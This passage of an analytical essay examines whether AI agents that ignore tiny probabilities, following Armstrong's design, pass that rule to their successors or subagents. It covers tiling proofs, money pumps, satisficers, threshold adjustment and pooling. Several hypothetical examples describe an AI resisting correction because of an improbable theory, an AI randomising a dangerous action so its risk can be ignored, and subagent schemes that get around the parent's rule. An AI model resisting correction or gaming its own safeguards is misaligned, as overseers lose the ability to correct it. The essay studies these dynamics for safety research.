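Armstrong's agent makes a single choice that settles everything it will ever do. Armstrong writes the threshold as ε and the utility function, which need not have an upper limit, as u. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It considers every possible policy M. A policy is a complete plan that gives a response to anything the agent might observe, and it may include random choices.
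2. For each policy, it works out the probability of every level of utility if it adopts that policy.
3. It finds an upper cap, max(M), which is the lowest level that utility has a probability of at most ε of reaching or exceeding. It also finds a lower cap, min(M), the highest level for which the probability of doing that badly or worse is at most ε.
4. It treats any utility above the upper cap as equal to that cap, and any utility below the lower cap as equal to the lower one. It then calculates the expected utility of the policy, written Eε(u).
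5. It adopts the policy with the highest Eε(u).

Suppose one policy yields 1,000 units for certain, and another gives up 5 of those units for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^15. If ε is one in a million, the second policy's score is capped at 995, because the chance of getting more is below ε. The agent therefore prefers the first policy. The design applies its caps once, to the final results of a whole policy. It caps extreme results, as Kosonen's stochastic discounting does, whereas tail discounting deletes them. Armstrong prefers this design to a fixed ceiling on utility because the problem comes from high utility combined with low probability, and any fixed ceiling would be arbitrary.

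One commenter argued that the design disguises a disagreement about values. If an agent won't give up 1 unit for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, then the prize isn't worth that much to it, and its builders should write down what they really value. The commenter also said the design has intransitive preferences. Armstrong answered that after its one choice the agent is a standard maximiser of the capped utility, so the problem doesn't arise. Each policy gets a single score, so the agent's ranking of policies can't be circular.

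But the definitions imply that the agent must also keep to the policy it chose. Suppose policy M gives a 1.5-in-a-million chance of 1,000 units and otherwise nothing, while policy N gives 0.001 units for certain and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of 1,000 more. The agent chooses M, which scores 0.0015, over N, which scores only 0.001 because the agent caps its payoff at that amount. If the agent then fixed the cap at M's level of 1,000 and chose again, N would score about 0.0019 and would win. A successor that inherited the cap as a fixed number could therefore choose differently from one that inherited the procedure for setting it.

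### Keeping to a plan

Armstrong's caps, like tail discounting, violate independence, so an agent that applied them one step at a time would be open to money pumps. Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences*, also from 2015, describes this as a pressure on such agents to turn themselves into expected-utility maximisers, since they otherwise lose resources for nothing. Choosing a whole policy at once can relieve this pressure because the agent then has no later choices in which to contradict itself.

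*On The Independence Axiom* explains why this works, using a result Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows through on its plans and decides at each stage by considering only what is still possible. An agent can avoid the money pump by keeping the first requirement and giving up the second. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

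A resolute policy can be uncomfortable. In the earlier example, a discounter with a threshold of 0.02 has a 2 per cent chance of facing a coin toss for either a $1 gain or a $1,000,000 loss. It plans to take the toss because the overall chance of the loss is only 1 per cent, which is below its threshold. If the toss is then offered, an agent that reconsidered would pay to get out of it, but a resolute agent goes through with it and accepts an even chance of losing $1,000,000 for an even chance of gaining $1.

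A parent that chooses this way can avoid being money-pumped without replacing its rule. But its successor will usually start work after the parent has made the plan, and will know things the parent did not. If the successor runs the same procedure afresh, it may arrive at a different plan.

### Information that makes no difference

Armstrong proves that in one case the successor can safely run the procedure from scratch. Let X be a random event that does not affect utility. If the agent designs its successors before learning X, and they begin work after learning it, the agent will make them equivalent to copies of itself, though they may break ties differently. The theorem assumes that only the successors' decisions matter, not how they think.

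The result is less obvious than it sounds, because the parent's best policy may use an irrelevant event to randomise. In an invented example, an action brings 1 unit of benefit but has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a billion units. With the threshold ε at one in a million, always taking the action scores 1 − 1,500 = −1,499, while never taking it scores zero. If the agent takes the action only when a public die shows a number from 1 to 4, the chance of the loss falls to one in a million, the agent ignores it, and the policy scores about 0.67. (This design can therefore encourage an agent to randomise whether it takes a dangerous action, so that the chance of harm is low enough to ignore.) A successor that already knows how the die fell can no longer use that roll to randomise.

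Armstrong's proof replaces the public die with a private one. The agent has its own source of randomness, so it can form a second policy that ignores the public die and uses an internal roll instead, but is otherwise the same as the first. Neither roll affects utility, so each level of utility is equally likely under both policies, and they get the same score.

Suppose a successor has seen the public die and runs the procedure from scratch. The second policy is still optimal, whatever the die showed, because seeing it hasn't changed the odds of anything that matters to utility. If the successors break ties in favour of that policy, they will jointly carry it out, and the parent will get the highest score available to it. In the example, a successor that saw a 5 makes its own roll and acts with probability two-thirds, rather than simply refusing to act.

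The word "irrelevant" greatly limits the theorem. A successor is useful largely because it will learn relevant things, such as which gambles people offer it, and this can raise a possibility's probability above the threshold. Armstrong's own coupon examples show that a parent may then want its successors to have a different threshold.

The theorem also requires the successors to choose whole policies, as the parent does. It doesn't cover a successor that applies the threshold to each decision separately, and no real AI could examine every possible policy in enough detail. Armstrong expects most practical approximations to the design to be unstable, and doesn't say what they would turn into.

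### A tiling proof for agents that choose whole policies

Demski and colleagues prove a result about whether an agent using UDT 1.1 would ever prefer a policy that includes modifying itself. The result doesn't require the information to be irrelevant. UDT 1.1 is the version of updateless decision theory that picks the policy with the highest expected utility in a single step. The earlier UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time and needs a harder proof.

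In the model, a self-modifying action replaces some of the agent's later responses with others. Every policy π has an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. If π has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron and then behave differently, eff(π) has it pretend to use the iron and then choose the new behaviour anyway.

The proof assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility may depend on whether it walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++ or Python. Without some such assumption, no tiling theorem could hold, because the environment could penalise agents for staying the same.

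Take any self-modifying policy πm. Its effective version, eff(πm), contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective version. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness

E(u | πm) = E(u | eff(πm))

For every policy that involves self-modification, then, there is an equally good one that does not. The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

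The theorem is about ordinary expected utility, and its Policy Fairness assumption is too weak for an agent like Armstrong's, which ignores probabilities below a threshold ε. A certain 1,000 units and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^12 units have the same expected utility, but if ε is one in a million, the agent scores the first at 1,000 and the second at zero. Two policies could therefore satisfy Policy Fairness and still get different scores from this agent.

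The proof does carry over if fairness applies to the whole distribution of utility. No source states this extension, but it follows from the definitions. Assume that if two policies have the same effective behaviour, then they give the same probability of reaching every level of utility. Armstrong's agent calculates both caps and the capped expectation from those probabilities alone, so

Eε(u | πm) = Eε(u | eff(πm))

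and again the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The same argument works for tail discounting, or for any other rule that scores a policy only by how likely it makes each level of utility. The stronger assumption is hardly less plausible than the original one. If the world responds only to what an agent does, then two agents that do the same things face the same chances of every result.

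Demski and colleagues do not find their theorem very satisfying, because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and so never has to trust a later version of itself to work something out. They also say that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because a realistic agent has to do new thinking in new situations. The extension to discounting has the same weakness.

### When the parent is indifferent

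An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent to doing so. The proof shows that each self-modifying policy ties with another policy, but gives no reason to choose one over the other. Armstrong's proof similarly shows that copies achieve the highest possible score, but not that other designs would do worse. The results therefore support reflective consistency but not reflective stability.

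Many of these ties are harmless. A parent might rewrite its code to run faster without changing its decisions. It might also replace the rule with a long table of the decisions the rule has already produced. The successor would no longer contain the rule, but the table would score just as well as long as it covered every situation the successor met. Under the UDT 1.1 theorem, the successor keeps the plan, and it keeps the rule only if the plan requires it.

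Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds however the agent breaks ties, but it guarantees good behaviour only in the situations the agent's actual choices lead to. A modified agent could still act badly in situations it should never reach. An agent that ignores tiny probabilities also gives no weight to situations it could reach but considers sufficiently unlikely, so it ranks two designs equally if they differ only in those situations.

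If rewriting the rule took even a little effort, an agent that was otherwise indifferent would leave it alone. In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, because otherwise it would be making an effort for no improvement. The risk of botching the rewrite could have the same effect. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as certain to work, but *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. If the chance of a botched rewrite is above the rule's threshold, a discounter has a further reason not to try.

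These considerations are weaker when the parent builds a separate successor, because it then has to write a design instead of leaving its own unchanged. Copying its own code may take the least work, but a plain maximiser could be simpler to build because it needs no caps.

A tie-breaker in the parent's rule could also count against the copy. When a copy and a maximiser tie, the parent compares their ordinary expected utilities. That comparison includes the improbable prizes the parent had ignored, which may favour the maximiser.

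## The case that successors will drop the rule

Agents that don't maximise expected utility are often thought to turn into agents that do, largely because of an argument about satisficers, which accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a set target. If the argument also applied to agents that ignore tiny probabilities, those agents would build maximisers as successors. But it may not apply, because they still rank designs that a satisficer would find equally acceptable.

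### Why a satisficer would become a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is 9. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality between expected utilities:

E(U if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U if an agent satisfices U)

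If a satisficer can reach its target, it can also do so by becoming a maximiser, as long as nobody penalises it for being one. A maximiser can use any strategy the satisficer could, and it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, which a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple, the easiest course for the satisficer is to become a maximiser and work out the strategy afterwards.

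A commenter on the post described a case in which an agent can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, because they meet her target, so her expectation at the start is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would take the 10, so its expectation would be 9. Sally therefore meets her target only if she becomes a maximiser before the toss.

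Armstrong accepted the example and concluded from it that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance, as an updateless agent does, would not need to rewrite itself, because it would already behave as a maximiser in cases like Sally's. Other commenters objected that a satisficer already expecting to reach its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser also meets the target, while remaining a satisficer might not.

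### Whether the argument covers discounters

The inequality favours the maximiser because a satisficer judges designs by expected utility, which is what a maximiser maximises. A discounter judges designs by discounted expected utility, so the same reasoning favours a successor that maximises that instead. Another comment on the post illustrates the difference with a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. This gamble has an expected value of 10, so a satisficer with a target of 9 will accept it. A discounter values it at nothing and would consider a successor that gave up paperclips for it wasteful.

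The argument does apply to a discounter that satisfices when it chooses designs. An AI with limited time might build the first design whose discounted score is high enough. In the earlier example, building a maximiser reduced the parent's expected score by 0.05 units, so a copy might score 1,000 and a maximiser 999.95. A parent that accepts anything above 900 would accept either, and would probably build whichever was easier.

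Armstrong assumed that an agent can easily become a maximiser. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, discussing a different kind of agent that is meant to allow its own shutdown, points out that artificial agents can copy themselves perfectly by duplicating a long list of parameters. To build a successor that lacked one disposition but kept all its abilities, the agent would have to work out which parameters to change, probably by setting up further training. For AI systems of that sort, making an exact copy would therefore be the easiest option.

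Not every agent that stops short of maximising would choose to become a maximiser. In 2017 Armstrong described the doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep expected utility between a floor and a ceiling. In one of his cases, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and pick one as its utility. If the floor and ceiling lie just below and just above ½, the agent can satisfy both by picking at random. A maximiser would always pick the larger number and average ⅔, which is above the ceiling, so the agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong did not think the design was useful in itself, and claimed only that it doesn't turn into a maximiser directly.

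A discounter has similar protection, because a maximiser usually does worse by the discounter's standard. But this protection works only when the parent gives some weight to what the maximiser would sacrifice.

### How a tie-breaker could favour a maximiser

Suppose a parent AI that ignores tiny probabilities must choose between a copy of itself and a successor that maximises expected utility. If every sacrifice the maximiser would make is too improbable to count, the parent ranks the two equally. A parent that breaks ties by ordinary expected utility would then choose the maximiser. No source states this conclusion, but it follows from the definitions.

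In the earlier example, the parent built a copy because a 1 per cent chance of being offered a bad gamble made it count the 5-unit cost, while it ignored a prize worth a million units on average. If the chance of the offer is instead one in ten million, and the threshold is still one in a million, the parent ignores the cost as well as the prize, so the designs tie. The maximiser then wins the tie-breaker by 10^-7 × (1,000,000 − 5) ≈ 0.1 units.

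The parent therefore gives its successor the rule if it expects the successor to meet tempting long shots, and drops the rule if it thinks this very unlikely. Without the rule, the successor is a maximiser that will give weight to every long shot it meets, including any the parent did not foresee.

Such ties must be exact, so they are less common than the example suggests. Suppose the parent is uncertain about many other things, and its final total could be anywhere from 900 to 1,100 units. Tail discounting removes only the best and worst millionth of that range. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing 5 units then slightly lowers some totals in the middle, so the parent prefers the copy without needing a tie-breaker. But if the parent discounts differences and uses the copy as its baseline, the background uncertainty cancels out and the tie returns.

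A narrower tie-breaker would avoid the problem. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) examines discounters that break ties only by statewise dominance. An agent with this tie-breaker would still take a free chance of a million dollars, but it would not rank the maximiser above the copy, because the maximiser does worse whenever it pays for the gamble and wins nothing. However, Kosonen shows that this tie-breaker leads the agent to violate continuity, another of the axioms behind expected utility.

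### Pooling the long shots

A parent might also keep the threshold in its successors' code but prevent it from having any effect. A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* suggested that an AI could do this by creating a subagent that acts as an insurer. The AI gives the insurer a stock of paperclips and ensures that all its other subagents can contact the insurer, which then buys their improbable prizes at roughly their expected value. A subagent that would have ignored a prize can now gain a guaranteed number of paperclips by pursuing it.

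In an invented example, each of 10,000 subagents ignores probabilities below one in a million, and each can spend 5 units on a 0.5-in-a-million chance of winning a billion. The chance is worth 500 units on average, but a subagent acting alone ignores it. If the insurer offers 400 units for the rights to the prize, the subagent gains 395 for certain, so it takes the gamble. The insurer now holds 10,000 independent chances, and the probability that at least one will win is about 0.5 per cent, far above the threshold. The insurer therefore takes the prizes into account, and the group as a whole behaves much like a maximiser.

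The scheme depends on each subagent caring about its own holdings. If the subagents all want as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who owns them, a payment from the insurer only moves paperclips from one owner to another and gives a subagent no new reason to gamble.

Whether the parent would create an insurer depends on how it applies its threshold. A parent with whole-policy discounting already considers the combined chance. If that chance is above the threshold, the parent already wants its subagents to take the gambles, and the insurer only carries out the parent's rule. If the combined chance is still too small, the parent counts only the costs and creates no insurer. With single-decision discounting, the scheme does get around the rule. The parent would ignore each gamble on its own, but the decision to create an insurer covers all of them at once. For a cost of 50,000 units,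 that decision brings prizes worth about 5 million on average.

Pooling also requires the chances to be independent. A strange theory with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true might give an AI a reason to resist correction. If the theory is either true for all the subagents or false for all of them, pooling would not raise that chance, and the rule would still tell the AI to ignore it.

In 2009, Armstrong made a more general version of the pooling argument, which *On The Independence Axiom* summarises. If an agent will face many independent gambles whose results add up, and the spread of each is limited, the total becomes predictable enough that only the averages matter. An agent that doesn't seek risk should then follow expected utility, even if it rejects the independence axiom. The post objects that the result fails when gains and losses multiply, as they do for an investor who reinvests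 everything.

Even where gains add up, long shots need an enormous number of repetitions. For the billion-unit prize, one gamble has an average result of 500 units and a standard deviation of about 707,000. The standard deviation of the result per gamble falls to 500 only after about two million gambles. An AI with millions of subagents might reach that number, but one that gets a few strange offers in its lifetime would not.

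Losses add up in the same way, which may be a more practical reason to drop the rule. Another commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a self-driving car that ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000. The car would often overtake into oncoming traffic. If each manoeuvre carried a risk just below the threshold, the car would have about a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 10,000 manoeuvres. A parent that considered the car's whole working life would count those crashes, and might prefer a driver that took every risk into account.

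### A money pump for discounters

The threat of exploitation might also push a parent to change its successor. Kosonen shows how a trader could profit from the earlier coin-toss example, in which the threshold is 0.02. The agent holds a ticket that pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise leads to the toss for a $1 gain or a $1,000,000 loss. The trader makes two offers:

1. Before anyone knows whether the toss will happen, the agent can pay a small fee, say half a cent, to swap its ticket for an identical one.
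2. If the agent refuses and the toss is about to happen, it can give up the toss and get nothing.

The agent knows both offers in advance. It would accept the second, because an even chance of losing a million dollars is well above its threshold. Refusing the first offer therefore gives it a 98 per cent chance of $1, worth $0.98. If it pays the fee, it will get no second offer and must go through with any toss. But at the start, the chance of losing the million is only 1 per cent, so the agent ignores the loss and values this option at 0.99 × $0.995 ≈ $0.985. It therefore pays the fee and, whatever happens, ends up half a cent worse off than if it had refused both offers.

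The agent pays the half-cent to remove its own later choice. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that agents who predict their later choices and plan around them cannot be money-pumped. Thornley objected in a comment that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the post's author accepted the correction. Kosonen's agent makes this kind of payment.

Kosonen considers several ways to avoid the fee. A resolute agent would refuse both offers and go through with any toss. Kosonen finds this untenable because the loss can be arbitrarily large and, once the toss is due, almost certain. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the agent would plan to accept a 95 per cent chance of ruin for a 5 per cent chance of $1, because the overall chance of ruin is only 1.9 per cent.

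The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation. An agent following it avoids any step that could lead, through choices it would find acceptable, to a result it would reject if it could choose among all the results directly. Kosonen adapts the policy to plans, because the ticket's result depends on chance. The agent's favourite plan is to refuse both offers. But refusing the first leads it to accept the second, and accepting the first means paying the fee. Both steps lead to plans the agent would reject, so self-regulation doesn't help it choose between them.

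A simpler policy is never to pay more for a plan that is available for less. This protects the agent from the original trader, but not from one who offers a ticket with very slightly different odds. The plans then differ, so the policy doesn't apply and the agent pays. Kosonen concludes that none of the standard policies gives the agent a plausible way to avoid exploitation.

A second money pump exploits the threshold. An agent whose chance of winning a great prize is just below the threshold will pay a fixed sum to raise that chance to the threshold, however small the increase. Kosonen considers this less worrying because the agent does get a higher chance of winning for its money. This pump also gives a parent no reason to change its successor, since the purchase is a good one by the parent's own rule.

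### Binding a successor or replacing it

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments against agents who claim to be resolute. If the agent still prefers to abandon its plan when the time comes, keeping to the plan means acting against its own preferences. If it changes its preferences to avoid this, it concedes that the original ones were defective. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it uses an option that was not part of the original problem, and Gustafsson adds that a trader can restore the problem by making that option too expensive.

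*On The Independence Axiom* replies that an agent which ranks whole courses of events wants the same thing at every stage, so it does not have to act against its preferences or change them. Armstrong's whole-policy discounter fits this description. Gustafsson would ask why, once the toss is due, an agent should still care about a plan that has lost its original advantage.

For an AI designing a successor, the option of binding is often a real one. It can write a successor that will refuse both offers, and Kosonen observes that a discounter would lock in the toss beforehand if it could. The parent's valuation of three possible successors follows from the definitions, though no source compares them:

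| Successor | What it does | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to the original plan | Refuses both offers and keeps the toss | $0.99 |
| Single-decision discounter | Pays the fee and keeps the toss | about $0.985 |
| Expected-utility maximiser | Refuses the fee and gives up the toss | $0.98 |

The parent would pay up to about half a cent to bind its successor. If binding costs more, the parent would rather build a copy and let the trader exploit it than build a maximiser, because a maximiser gives up a toss that the parent wants to keep. A single money pump therefore gives the parent a reason to restrict its successor, but not to remove the rule.

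The ranking changes if the successor will face the same trader repeatedly. With three independent tickets, a single-decision discounter pays three fees and has a 2.97 per cent chance of losing at least one toss. A parent that considers all three tickets together counts this loss, because its probability is above the threshold, and values the discounter at about −$29,700. It values a maximiser, which gives up every toss, at about $2.94. The parent therefore has a strong reason to replace the rule if its successor would otherwise apply the threshold to one decision at a time.

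This supports part of Armstrong's view that exploitation pushes agents which violate independence towards maximising expected utility. The pressure is strongest when a parent judges whole plans but its successor cannot. This may be common, since no real AI can work out a complete plan for everything it might meet. But a successor that replaces the rule with expected utility maximisation can still be exploited if its utilities are unlimited. Kosonen notes that such maximisers are open to other money pumps, because they violate versions of independence that cover infinitely many possibilities.

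### Whether the rule misdescribes what its builders value

Some critics think the rule was never needed, so an AI should drop it. One commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent*, who thought the design disguises a disagreement about values, gave the example of an outcome with utility 4/ε and probability ε/2, where ε is the threshold. The expected value is 2 units, yet Armstrong's agent refuses to give up 1 unit for a chance at the outcome. In the commenter's view, builders who want this refusal must either distrust the AI's probabilities or hold different values from the ones they gave it.

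Armstrong replied that people don't have utility functions. They have desires, moral feelings and principles, which they must turn into numbers. One such principle is to treat the happiness of similar beings similarly, which naturally leads to a utility with no upper limit. People are firm in their values about everyday events but much more tentative about extreme ones, so Armstrong's design follows the simple model except where mugging becomes possible.

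Another commenter accepted that people have no ready-made utility function, but argued that the one that best fits their attitudes has an upper limit. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, someone whose utilities have no limit must be willing to pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of some sufficiently large reward. The commenter would not pay that for such a small chance of any reward, and doubted that anyone else would. The definition supports the commenter's argument, but builders can't use it to work out where to set the limit.

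If the objection is right, a parent or its builders could replace the rule with a ceiling on utility, and the successor might keep much of the protection. In the earlier correction example, an AI resisted because of a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10^15 units. If no loss could count for more than 10^11 units, the expected loss from that chance would be only 100 units, compared with the 1,000 in favour of accepting. The AI would then accept correction simply by maximising expected utility, without the rule.

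The replacement does not exactly match the old rule. At a probability of 0.5 in a million, which the old rule would ignore, a loss of 10^11 units counts as 50,000 units, so the successor resists. To match the old rule for every probability below one in a million, the ceiling on losses would have to be about a billion units. The successor would then treat a certain loss of a billion and a certain loss of a trillion as equally bad. A discounting parent cares about that difference, so it would count the ceiling as a defect if it saw a real chance of such losses.

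## The case that the threshold will be changed to suit the successor

A parent that keeps small-probability discounting still has to give its successor a threshold, and its own may not suit the successor. If a million copies of an agent each ignore a risk that is negligible for one of them, the combined risk can be serious. The parent can foresee this, so it may want to pass on the rule with a different threshold.

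### Armstrong's coupon worlds

*Anti-Pascaline agent* contains a theorem about this choice. The parent follows Armstrong's whole-policy design, which caps the best and worst results of a complete plan. It sends out subagents that repeat the calculation for each decision separately, and it controls only their threshold. Armstrong proves that in some worlds the parent chooses a lower threshold than its own, which is a step towards ordinary maximising, but that in others it chooses a higher threshold or keeps the same one.

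The proof consists of seven worlds in which someone offers a subagent coupons. A coupon pays 1 unit with a stated probability, and a double coupon pays 2. Each costs t² units, where t is the parent's threshold. If t is one in a million, the price is a trillionth of a unit, which only breaks ties.

| World | Offer to the subagent | Chance of winning anything, seen from the start | Parent's best plan | Subagent's threshold |
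|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | A coupon with probability 0.75t | 0.75t | Refuse | Leave at t |
| W2 | A coupon with probability 1.5t | 1.5t | Buy | Leave at t |
| W3 | A coupon with probability 0.75t, offered twice | About 1.5t | Buy both | Lower to below 0.75t |
| W4 | Half the time, a coupon with probability 1.5t; otherwise nothing | 0.75t | Refuse | Raise to above 1.5t |
| W5 | Half the time, a coupon with probability 1.5t; otherwise a double coupon with probability 1.5t | 1.5t | Buy either | Leave at t |
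| W6 | Half the time, a coupon with probability 0.75t; otherwise a double coupon with probability 1.5t | 1.125t | Buy either | Lower to below 0.75t |
| W7 | Half the time, a coupon with probability 0.75t; otherwise a double coupon with probability 1.05t | 0.9t | Refuse either | Raise to above 1.05t |

In W1 and W2 there is only one choice, which looks the same to the parent and the subagent, so they agree. In W3, a subagent with the parent's threshold would refuse both coupons, since each has too small a chance of winning on its own. The parent considers the two chances together and wants the subagent to buy both. In W4, the subagent decides only after the offer has arrived, when the chance of winning is 1.5t. The parent also considers that the offer may not come, which halves the chance to 0.75t, below the threshold.

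In W5, the chance of winning 2 units is only 0.75t, so the parent caps the double prize at 1. The chance of winning at least 1 is still 1.5t, so both coupons are worth buying. In W6, a subagent that kept the parent's threshold would buy only the double coupon, giving an overall chance of 0.75t, which the parent treats as zero. If the subagent will also buy the weaker coupon when offered that one, the overall chance rises to 1.125t and both purchases become worthwhile. In W7, the two coupons together give a chance of only 0.9t, so the parent raises the subagent's threshold to stop it from buying the double coupon.

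The theorem shows what can happen in worlds built for the purpose, not how common such worlds are. It also doesn't show that the parent needs its subagent to have a threshold. In W2, W3, W5 and W6, an expected-utility maximiser would buy exactly what the parent wants. It does worse only in W1, W4 and W7, where it wastes the price of a coupon. Armstrong does not say this, but it follows from the definitions. A parent that expected only worlds like W3 could therefore lower the threshold to zero.

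### How often the choice will come up

The parent lowers the threshold for its successors when their small individual risks add up to a large one. Suppose a parent with a threshold of one in a million is about to release a million copies of a subagent, each of which will face an independent 1-in-10-million chance of some disaster. With the parent's threshold, each copy would ignore the risk. But the probability that at least one copy meets with disaster is 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 per cent, which is far above the parent's threshold. The parent therefore has reason to give the copies a threshold below 1 in 10 million.

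The parent raises the subagent's threshold when a chance depends on an unlikely situation. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a subagent will end up in a situation where it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of winning a great prize. In that situation, the subagent would count the prize. But from the start, the chance of winning it is only 1 in 10 million, so the parent ignores the prize and counts only what the subagent would spend trying to win it. To prevent the attempt, the parent would need to give the subagent a threshold above 1 in 10,000.

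One formula covers both effects. No source states it, but it follows from the definitions if the chances are small, independent and equal, and the stakes are alike. If a choice will come up n times on average, and each occasion carries a probability p, the overall probability is about n × p. The parent counts it when n × p is greater than t. A single-decision subagent will count the same things as the parent if its threshold is

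t / n

In W3 the choice comes up twice, so the suitable threshold is t/2, and the subagent buys the coupons that each have a 0.75t chance of paying out. In W4 the choice comes up 0.5 times on average, so the threshold is 2t, and the subagent refuses the coupon that has a 1.5t chance of paying out. If a thousand subagents each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching some situation, the expected number of times it came up, n, would be 1, and the parent could keep the threshold at t.

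The adjustment can be large. The self-driving car that ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 had about a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 10,000 manoeuvres. A parent that applied the 1 in 10,000 threshold to the car's whole working life would give the car a threshold of 1 in 100 million for each manoeuvre. The car would then weigh each risk of a crash against the time saved by overtaking.

The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* reaches a similar formula without discussing successors. It proposes that an agent ignore a probability if, over all the deals of that kind it could make in its lifetime, it would expect the event to happen less than once. In the post's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible activities:

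| Activity | Time per attempt | Expected utility per attempt | Probability of paying off | Expected payoffs in 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 | 333 |
| B | 3 | An enormous number | 1 in 100 trillion | About 3 in a trillion |
| C | 5 | 20 | 1 in 100 | 2 |

The agent ignores B and chooses C, because always choosing C is worth 4,000 and always choosing A is worth 2,000. Suppose (this step is not in the post) that the agent builds a successor that will run for only 100 units of time. Over that time, the expected number of payoffs from C is 0.2, so the successor ignores C and chooses A. The parent and successor follow the same rule but choose differently because the parent runs for ten times as long.

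The post concedes that "less than once" is too lax, since people who followed it would not wear seat belts. It suggests a smaller number that reflects the agent's attitude to risk, but finds no principled way to set it. A commenter added that the rule is very sensitive near the boundary. Someone who lives for 80 years would ignore a dreadful event that happens every 80.01 years, but devote their life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Another commenter replied that uncertainty about the length of the life makes this change less abrupt. Even so, when a parent chooses a threshold, a small error in estimating how often a choice will arise could determine whether its successor ignores a danger or cares about little else.

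In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao takes the point about repeated choices further, arguing that if the whole series of decisions should guide each one, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. That would push the threshold towards zero. But repetition helps only if the series is long enough for the probability involved. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* considers a deal with a 10^-21 probability of success. An agent that took it every second for 60 years would do so about 1.9 billion times and still have a 99.9999999998 per cent chance of never winning. A million such agents would have a combined chance of winning of about 1.9 in a million. A parent with a threshold of one in a million would therefore ignore the deal for a single successor but would want a fleet of a million to take it.

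*Closest stable alternative preferences* predicts that the same difference in scale will affect how far agents change. An agent that makes one decision is under no pressure to become an expected-utility maximiser, while one that makes trillions of related decisions is under a lot. AI systems that run as many copies and make many small decisions are closer to the second case, so pooling is likely to be the stronger effect for routine risks. But few successors will ever receive an offer like the mugger's, and the parent may want those that do to use a higher threshold than its own.

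### Why one threshold may not be enough

A successor that meets both kinds of choice may need two thresholds, and Armstrong's model allows it only one. In an invented example, the parent's threshold is one in a million, and its subagent will receive these offers:

- Twice, for certain, someone offers a 0.75-in-a-million chance of a million units, at a price of 0.01 units.
- With a probability of one half, someone also offers a 1.5-in-a-million chance of a billion units, at a price of 2 units.

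The parent wants its subagent to accept the million-unit offers, whose combined chance is 1.5 in a million. It wants the subagent to refuse the other. Seen from the start, the chance of winning the billion is only 0.75 in a million, so the parent caps that prize at a million. The offer then adds 0.75 units to the plan and costs 1 unit on average. The ideal plan scores 1.48, but no single threshold produces it:

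| Subagent's threshold | What it accepts | Value to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 in a million | Everything | 1.23 |
| One in a million, as the parent has | Only the billion-unit offer | −1 |
| Above 1.5 in a million | Nothing | 0 |

The parent lowers the threshold and accepts one purchase it doesn't want. Copying its own threshold exactly is the worst of the three options.

A more serious difficulty is that Armstrong's model assumes the gains and losses from different decisions are independent. Take the AI that accepts correction because it ignores a one-in-a-billion view on which accepting would lose 10^15 units. Suppose its threshold is one in a million and it is about to release a million copies, each of which will also face an independent routine hazard. The formula gives the copies a threshold of one in a trillion. That threshold suits the hazards, but the one-in-a-billion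 view is a thousand times more probable than that, so each copy takes the view into account and resists correction.

The parent did not want this. Pooling does not raise the probability of a view that all the copies share, so the parent still ignores that view. It does count the loss of 1,000 units for each copy that resists correction, or a billion units if operators try to correct them all. It would have to compare that loss with the damage from routine hazards, and might leave the threshold unchanged. No source works through this case, but the result follows from applying the definitions to chances that the copies share.

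Pooling is more dangerous when the risks are linked so that one of them is certain to occur. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* described an inverse lottery, in which 10,000 people take tickets and each receives $1, except for one randomly chosen loser who must pay $20,000. If 10,000 copies of an AI all ignored probabilities below 1 in 1,000, each would ignore its 1 in 10,000 chance of losing and take a ticket. Together they would collect $9,999 and pay $20,000. Because the $10,001 loss is certain, a parent that owned all the copies would count it whatever its threshold.

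Armstrong points out that the threshold need not be the same for high and low utilities. A parent could therefore lower its successor's threshold for losses and keep a higher one for gains. A car would then take small risks of a crash seriously but still ignore a mugger's promises. This change would not protect the car from a mugger's threats, or help in the correction example, where the strange view is a reason to fear a loss.

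### Evidence that arrives after the plan

Conditioning, the effect in W4, has a further consequence for agents that choose a whole policy, deciding in advance how to respond to any evidence they might see. They give a response little weight if the evidence that would call for it is improbable, so they may not act on a danger even when evidence later shows it to be quite likely.

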